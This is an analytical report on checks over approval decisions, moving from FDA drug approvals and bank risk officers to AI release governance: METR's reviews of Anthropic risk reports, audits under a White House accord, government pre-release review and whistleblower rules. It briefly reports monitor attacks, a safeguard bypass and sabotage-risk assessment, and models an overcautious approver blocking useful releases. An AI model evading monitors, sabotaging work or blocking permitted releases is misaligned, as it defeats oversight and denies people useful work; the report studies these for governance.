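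December accounted for 15 per cent of drug approvals in the United States and 21 per cent of those elsewhere, whereas an even spread would give about 8 per cent. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the three Asian countries. No agency had a formal target for these dates, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

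Drugs approved in December later had about 23 per cent more reports of adverse effects in the United States (95 per cent range: 0 to 51) and 18 per cent more in the EU (6 to 32). Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month had 24 per cent more reports in the United States and 8 per cent more in the EU. The December drugs had even more reports in years when officials had left more of their approvals until December.

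Cohen and colleagues checked whether officials had saved their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review. They also checked whether companies timed risky applications to fall due in December, and found that drugs due then had no more adverse effects than others. This is evidence against strategic timing by companies, but it also fits poorly with the desk-clearing theory. If December reviews are lax, drugs due that month should have somewhat more adverse effects, unless few of them get their decision then.

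The statistics may also be less precise than they look. The paper counts a drug once for each disease it treats, and it allows for correlation between drugs for the same disease but not between entries for the same drug. On balance, the holiday pattern is strong evidence that officials' habits affect when they approve drugs, and moderate evidence that this affects safety.

Regulators may hurry to approve drugs, but not to reject them, because people count approvals. Nobody can point to the patients a rejected drug would have injured. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping the number of approvals in any month, or holding those made just before a break until a second review in January. An AI company could do the same with models approved in the last days before a promised launch, though the reviewers would need to be able to delay the launch.

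### The FDA's national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a much larger cut in review times. Companies whose products served national priorities could win a voucher that would shorten the review from 10–12 months to one or two, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. Vouchers also became part of the White House's bargaining over drug prices. When two makers of obesity drugs agreed to lower their prices, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both in time for the press conference, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*, an Associated Press account based largely on anonymous sources.

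FDA scientists and their immediate supervisors had nearly always decided whether to approve drugs. Under the voucher programme, a committee of senior officials voted instead, and the staff reviewers had no vote. Approval still required a signature. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, declined to sign. The deputy commissioner Sara Brenner, who was next in line, also declined after looking into whether she had the legal authority. The job then went to Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer. A signature certifies that a drug meets the FDA's standards and can draw the signer into lawsuits, so personal responsibility rightly made two officials careful. But their refusals did not stop the process, because the agency's leaders could assign the signature to someone else.

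The Independent also described pressure to skip steps. The FDA normally takes 60 days to check that an application is complete before the review begins. Eli Lilly wanted this done in one week for its obesity pill, and they settled on two weeks. When reviewers pointed out gaps in the application, a senior official told them, "If the science is sound then you can overlook the regulations." *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says* (Sutter, 2026) reports that Richard Pazdur, a former head of the drug centre, said the firewall between political appointees and reviews had been breached. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS's *DIA* reported.

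The health department's spokesman, Andrew Nixon, answered that the programme put "gold standard scientific review" first and that reviewers could adjust timelines. Some of the programme's results count in its favour. One of its first approvals was a drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had cut deaths by 54 per cent in a late-stage trial. Others were easy cases, such as a version of an antibiotic first approved in 2002. The agency also rejected at least one voucher drug, so a voucher did not guarantee approval.

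Makary left in May 2026. In June the drug centre's new acting head confirmed in a memo that a predecessor, Tracy Beth Høeg, had interfered in the review of the diabetes drug Tzield, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*. Six anonymous sources told Reuters that the FDA had quietly shelved the programme by November, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The agency said work was "ongoing" and career staff were evaluating the applications. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* reported that the nine products still waiting might return to normal review times.

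The FDA had by then approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. In the JAMA study, 32 per cent of ordinary approvals had a safety problem within about 12 years. At that rate, about four of the 12 would have one. Even if the fast reviews doubled that number, nobody would know for years, and 12 drugs would be too few to show whether fast reviews are less safe.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

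Unlike the drug studies, which compare approvers under different amounts of pressure, research on banks looks at the standing of the people who resist pressure. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large American banks, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. The score reflects whether a bank had an officer in charge of risk across the whole company, how important that officer was and how well the board oversaw risk.

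Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to assets in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Their shares also fell less on their worst days, which is the paper's main measure of exposure to large losses. A 2010 draft by Ellul and Yerramilli suggests that high-scoring banks did better partly because they held fewer mortgage securities that other financial companies had packaged without government backing.

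A cautious bank might both hire a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, in which case the officer may have changed nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that had taken heavy losses in the Russian crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk controls more than others afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. They therefore also compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, and found that its exposure to large losses tended to be lower in the year after its score had been higher. A permanently cautious culture can't explain this result, but a bank that had recently become more cautious might appoint a stronger officer and sell risky assets in the same year. Further tests suggested that this was not the full explanation, though Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the officer's effect is very difficult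 to separate from the effect of a change in the bank's caution.

Tobias Berg's 2015 study of mortgages handles selection better and comes closest to testing a veto. It used about 75,000 applications to a large European bank. Loan officers there could approve an application alone if its score met a cut-off, but otherwise needed a risk manager's consent. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their default rates probably comes from the risk manager. The bank also moved the cut-off during the study period, which let Berg compare similar applications with and without a risk manager. Berg found that involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half.

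This is the best statistical evidence that an approver without a sales target improves decisions, though it covers only borderline applications at one bank. It also measures only one kind of mistake, approving loans that default. Suppose four of 100 applicants would default, and a risk manager refuses 30, including three of those four. The default rate falls from 4 to 1.4 per cent, but the bank has turned away 27 applicants who would have repaid.

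### The cost of an approver who only fears harm

Drug regulators have a reason to be overcautious, because patients injured by a drug are usually easier to identify than patients who died waiting for one. Before 1992, the FDA had no deadline to offset this. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, approving it 14 months sooner saves nearly 1,200 more people.

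Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the user fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of no more than about 56,000. Cohen and colleagues calculate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year, but they assume the drug caused every extra death reported to regulators, and they say they cannot measure the benefits. Both calculations are imprecise, but together they suggest that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall while making the last-minute approvals worse.

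How cautious an approver should be also depends on what people lose by waiting. The usual standard of proof allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving an ineffective drug. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that this is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where a chance of about 25 per cent would be better, and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

In the earlier numerical example, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 100, an AI approver with a veto who feels all of the harm but only a fifth of the benefit will refuse any release with more than a 2 per cent chance of harm. Suppose that of 100 planned releases, 40 have a 1 per cent chance of harm, 40 have a 5 per cent chance and 20 have a 25 per cent chance. The cautious approver blocks the 5 per cent releases as well as the 25 per cent ones, and so loses 200 in expected net benefit. The approver with the launch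 bonus, who accepts up to a 30 per cent chance of harm, approves everything and loses 300. But if only five releases had a 25 per cent chance and 55 had a 5 per cent chance, the cautious approver would lose 275 and the approver with the bonus 75. Removing the approver's stake in the launch is therefore an improvement only if enough of the planned releases are dangerous.

A short delay loses much less of the benefit than a refusal. If the 10 units of benefit arrive evenly over a year, two weeks of extra testing lose about 0.4 units, and are worthwhile if they cut the chance of harm by more than 0.4 percentage points. Testing could easily achieve that at the invented company, given its warning about patient attackers. But an approver with no stake in the benefits has no reason to stop at two weeks. Thirteen such delays would lose half the year's benefit, even if the approver never refused a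 release. The FDA's remedy is a deadline, which brings back the pressure that the veto was supposed to resist.

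## Outside review, internal audit and protected dissent at AI companies

AI companies have mostly let outside reviewers, auditors or their own employees read and criticise the risk assessment, but left the release decision with the approver. This is a milder check than a cautious approver with a veto. Excessive caution does less harm when it comes from these critics, because they cannot block useful releases. But critics can improve a release only if they see the real evidence and finish their review before the launch.

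### How Anthropic chooses its reviewers

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer receives a Risk Report with almost nothing removed. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on the evidence, the reasoning and the passages Anthropic withheld from the public. The review mainly guards against a softened public summary, because someone outside the company can compare it with a fuller version.

Anthropic does not allow outside reviews by organisations with a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest either, or be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. Anthropic also says it will avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. It picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The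 Trust can therefore reject a reviewer it considers too lenient, but it cannot make Anthropic propose a stricter one.

The policy requires a full review only if a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, called these conditions narrow in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) and wrote that Anthropic would otherwise be "grading its own homework". By August the Trust had not used its newer power to request a review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

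Anthropic has sought more reviews than these conditions require, and it began doing so before the current policy existed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might sabotage human work. Anthropic published the report with an internal critique and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also showed METR the passages it had hidden from the public and asked whether hiding them was appropriate.

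### A survey of 16 employees

METR's most revealing review was of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

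The lowest answer the 16 participants could give was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 1 per cent. Five participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

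Following up only with people who give worrying answers can bias a survey even when everyone is honest. If six employees misread a question, three might answer too high and three too low. A company that questions only those who answered high will correct the first three mistakes and keep the others. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no sign that Anthropic had pressed its employees hard, but METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. The review also noted that Anthropic told employees in the survey's opening line that it would use their answers to rule a higher danger level in or out.

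METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons outside the report, such as its own tests and months of customers using Opus 4.6 with no credible accounts of it automating dangerous research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The review is good evidence that an outsider can catch a softened summary, but weak evidence about pressure to ship, because METR did not connect any of the flaws to a launch date.

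Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it removed nothing. It had also let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR published one review of the report as Anthropic first wrote it and another that allowed for expected corrections, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

### Reviews that finish after the launch

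METR's *Updates* gives the dates of its completed reviews, and the table compares them with the dates of Anthropic's reports.

| Anthropic's report | Report published | METR's review published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | None |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 days |
| Risk Report, automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | More than two months |
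| Risk Report, misaligned models | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
| Risk Report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

All five reviews, including the pilot, covered models that customers could already use. By the time METR finished the last one, Anthropic had also launched newer models. A review this late can embarrass a company into doing better next time, but it can't help the approver decide whether to release the model. Anthropic says it is working towards having reviews finished before its board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

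METR does test some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. These tests measure what the model does, while the reviews in the table examine the company's whole argument that the risk is acceptable. The approver needs both, because a company can draw a poor argument from accurate measurements.

If the invented company started a 67-day review when the assessor began work, four weeks before the 1 October launch, the review would end on 9 November and waiting for it would delay the launch by 39 days. With the earlier example's benefit of 10 and harm of 100, the delay is worthwhile if the review cuts the chance of harm by more than 1.1 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a model that might help a patient attacker, but unlikely for a minor update.

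Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that developers commonly give outside evaluators little time, limited access to the model and limited information, all of which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a short, narrow test might meet the requirement.

### METR employees inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.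 It can still remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute a removal.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compared this arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. A resident evaluator can notice that someone has cut a test or dropped the long sessions, which an outsider with only the finished report would probably miss. But unlike a bank, which cannot choose its inspectors or send them away, Anthropic can choose its evaluators, subject to the Trust's approval where its policy applies, and nothing in the published terms prevents it from ending the arrangement.

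Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

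Companies reasonably fear leaks, but the evidence that would help a competitor is often the evidence that matters most for understanding the risk. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the assessment, which a German site reprinted as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Access gave METR the information it needed, but METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than METR would like.

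METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it should not depend on any one developer for money, but it still depends on developers for access and free usage. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues for a network of university and nonprofit laboratories with their own computing power and stable funding. A larger pool of reviewers would also make it easier to assign them at random, as the Gujarat trial did.

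Some outside checks, like the Gujarat back-checks, directly test what is under review instead of relying only on documents. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, METR staff and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both attempts found new weaknesses.

### Audits under the White House accord

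Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits, though it does not plan to conduct them itself. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance, from the first, a time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company provides, to the fourth, continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

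On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord. It says each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives findings from both the team and the auditor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

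In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They aim for the board committees to meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by then, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the deadline for setting the standards for the controls they audit.

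Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, as they did under the old system in Gujarat, and there is no provision for back-checks. The auditors judge whether a company's controls work rather than whether a particular model should ship. An auditor could truthfully report that every control at the invented company worked as designed, even though nobody had designed a test for patient attackers.

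### Government review before release

The US government became involved in two releases in summer 2026, before it had a settled procedure. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for advanced models by 1 August.

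The first case involved Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and the resulting dispute led to export controls on Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The government and Anthropic had no shared scale for rating the severity of such a bypass, and a person familiar with the events told Axios that one might have prevented the controls. The second case involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the model's release over security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. After negotiations, OpenAI announced a wide release.

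Axios described both models as getting "nods from the government", but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. If so, the government accepted none of the risk. Yet a company that had just watched a rival face export controls would find it hard to ignore a government request, so officials have much of the power of a veto without signing a decision that anyone could later examine.

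Critics objected to the lack of published criteria. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" over the White House's vetting process. Without published criteria, companies cannot know in advance what will pass, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treated two companies alike. Officials also have superiors with other aims. The Department of War, for example, wants the newest models in use within 30 days of release, so one part of the government has a deployment target for products that another part reviews. With the FDA's priority vouchers, drug reviews became part of a political bargain over prices, and something similar could happen to AI reviews.

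Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not real oversight. She also doubted CAISI's independence because it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI also has a capacity problem. Axios reported that it had an annual operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million for the work the administration had assigned it.

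OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the talks over GPT-5.6 "a very productive process" and expected the next round to go better. He had good reason to be polite, since he would have to deal with the officials again. But he also said that a company needs to be confident in its safety claims, or "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". If developers generally believe this, even an informal review gives them a reason to test more before they approach the government.

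*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposed a firmer system in November 2026. The law it outlined would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's reviews of the August Risk Report took 67 and 83 days, so such a wait could give reviewers time to finish. However, the wait would apply to using the model in research, and the company could still sell it to the public in the meantime.

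David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. The objection has some force, since a resident team of evaluators costs a small developer proportionately more than it costs Anthropic. But the rules would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, and a power to block training could hurt Anthropic more than most.

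Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected to an earlier draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Calvin also thought the draft set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. A government veto that officials can almost never use would add little to a company's own sign-off.

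### Internal audit

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated its models' answers. A setting meant only for employees had switched off the filters and the logs that would have revealed the gap. Anthropic disclosed this in August and reported no clear malicious use, according to the Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The February Risk Report had not considered these platforms, so a reviewer could have checked every sentence in it without finding the problem.

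Finding such gaps is a job for internal audit. An auditor would check the company's claim that its filters are on, system by system. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), argues that an internal audit team could find risk controls that do not work, give the board a more accurate view of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also points out that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on having people who can recognise a bad practice.

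The White House accord's internal checking team comes close to internal audit, but whether it qualifies depends on whom it reports to. If it reports to the executive who runs the controls, it belongs to the second line of the IIA's model and is not internal audit.

In its policy, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that during the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late and had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability from some tests. The second lapse matters more, because it could make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had posed more than a minimal risk. A check limited to procedure would easily catch the late tests, but might miss the weak tests if the procedure did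 not specify the techniques.

For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the report's candour. The model wrote that the report was mostly frank, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. An AI reviewer has no bonus or career to protect and can read far more than a person. But Anthropic trained this one and controlled what it could see, so its independence is doubtful.

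### What approvers earn

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains how the company sets the salary, bonus or shares of the people who approve releases. Anthropic's stock market listing should reveal part of this, because American securities rules require most large listed companies to disclose what they pay the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives, and how they set that pay. The disclosure would cover the chief executive, who is one of Anthropic's two approvers. It would cover the other, the Responsible Scaling Officer, only if that person ranked among the best paid, and it would not cover ordinary assessors.

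An approver's shares may affect their judgment more than their salary does. Suppose an approver owns shares worth $50 million, news of a delay would lower the share price by 1 per cent, and a disaster would halve it. The delay would cost the approver $500,000 and the disaster $25 million, so someone thinking only of the shares would accept the delay only if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. Shares therefore give an approver some reason for caution, but harm to strangers adds to that reason only as far as it lowers the company's value.

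A company could reduce this conflict by paying approvers a fixed salary, or by having the board set their pay without advice from anyone responsible for meeting a deployment target. Disclosing how approvers are paid would at least let outsiders ask about launch bonuses, but the experiments on disclosure are a reason to do more.

### Employees who object

Employees who helped run the tests know things that outside reviewers are unlikely to ask about. Anthropic tries to use this knowledge by showing the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it promised to share the report with all staff who had regular clearance, but as the company grew it restricted some very sensitive material. If each of 200 readers independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a misleading passage, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one objection. Real readers are less independent,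 because they talk to each other and many hold shares in the company.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company promises to investigate, to protect staff who report from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it published an expanded procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help an assessor who suspects that a shortened test is wrong but isn't sure enough to accuse anyone. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Under such a promise, someone in Kokotajlo's position would not have had to risk shares to speak.

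Channels like these cannot make anyone act on what employees report. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, including GPT-6 Astra. He resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026). Robinson put more weight on culture than on particular rules. His role made him unusually well placed to judge, but his criticism is general and does not establish that anyone softened a particular report.

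California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter.

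In the invented company, the assessor would belong to the protected group, but an engineer on the product team probably would not. Even the assessor's complaint might not be covered, because dropping the long test sessions is not clearly a catastrophic danger, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the company's published framework had promised those sessions, though, dropping them could violate the law, and the assessor could report it safely. A detailed framework therefore protects dissent better than a vague one, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the framework vague.

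SB 53 does not specifically protect employees who talk to journalists, although much of what the public knows about rushed reviews at AI companies came from such employees. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It does protect some public disclosures, mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

### Surveys and ratings

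Experts tend to favour outside audits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 specialists in fields such as AI safety and critical infrastructure to judge 27 safety measures. Third-party audits before release were among the three that stood out, with more than 60 per cent of respondents agreeing that they would work in each of four risk areas. The survey measured expectations, and respondents had little experience to go on because few such audits had taken place.

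Companies score low in independent ratings. The 12 frontier safety frameworks in the study that used 65 criteria scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have scored only 52 per cent. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, had eight experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and the other five a D or lower.

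These ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company with a careful but secret approval process would score badly, and one with an excellent document that its managers ignore could score well. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off on its contractors' platforms throughout the months in 2025 when both groups of raters were working, and neither group could have known.
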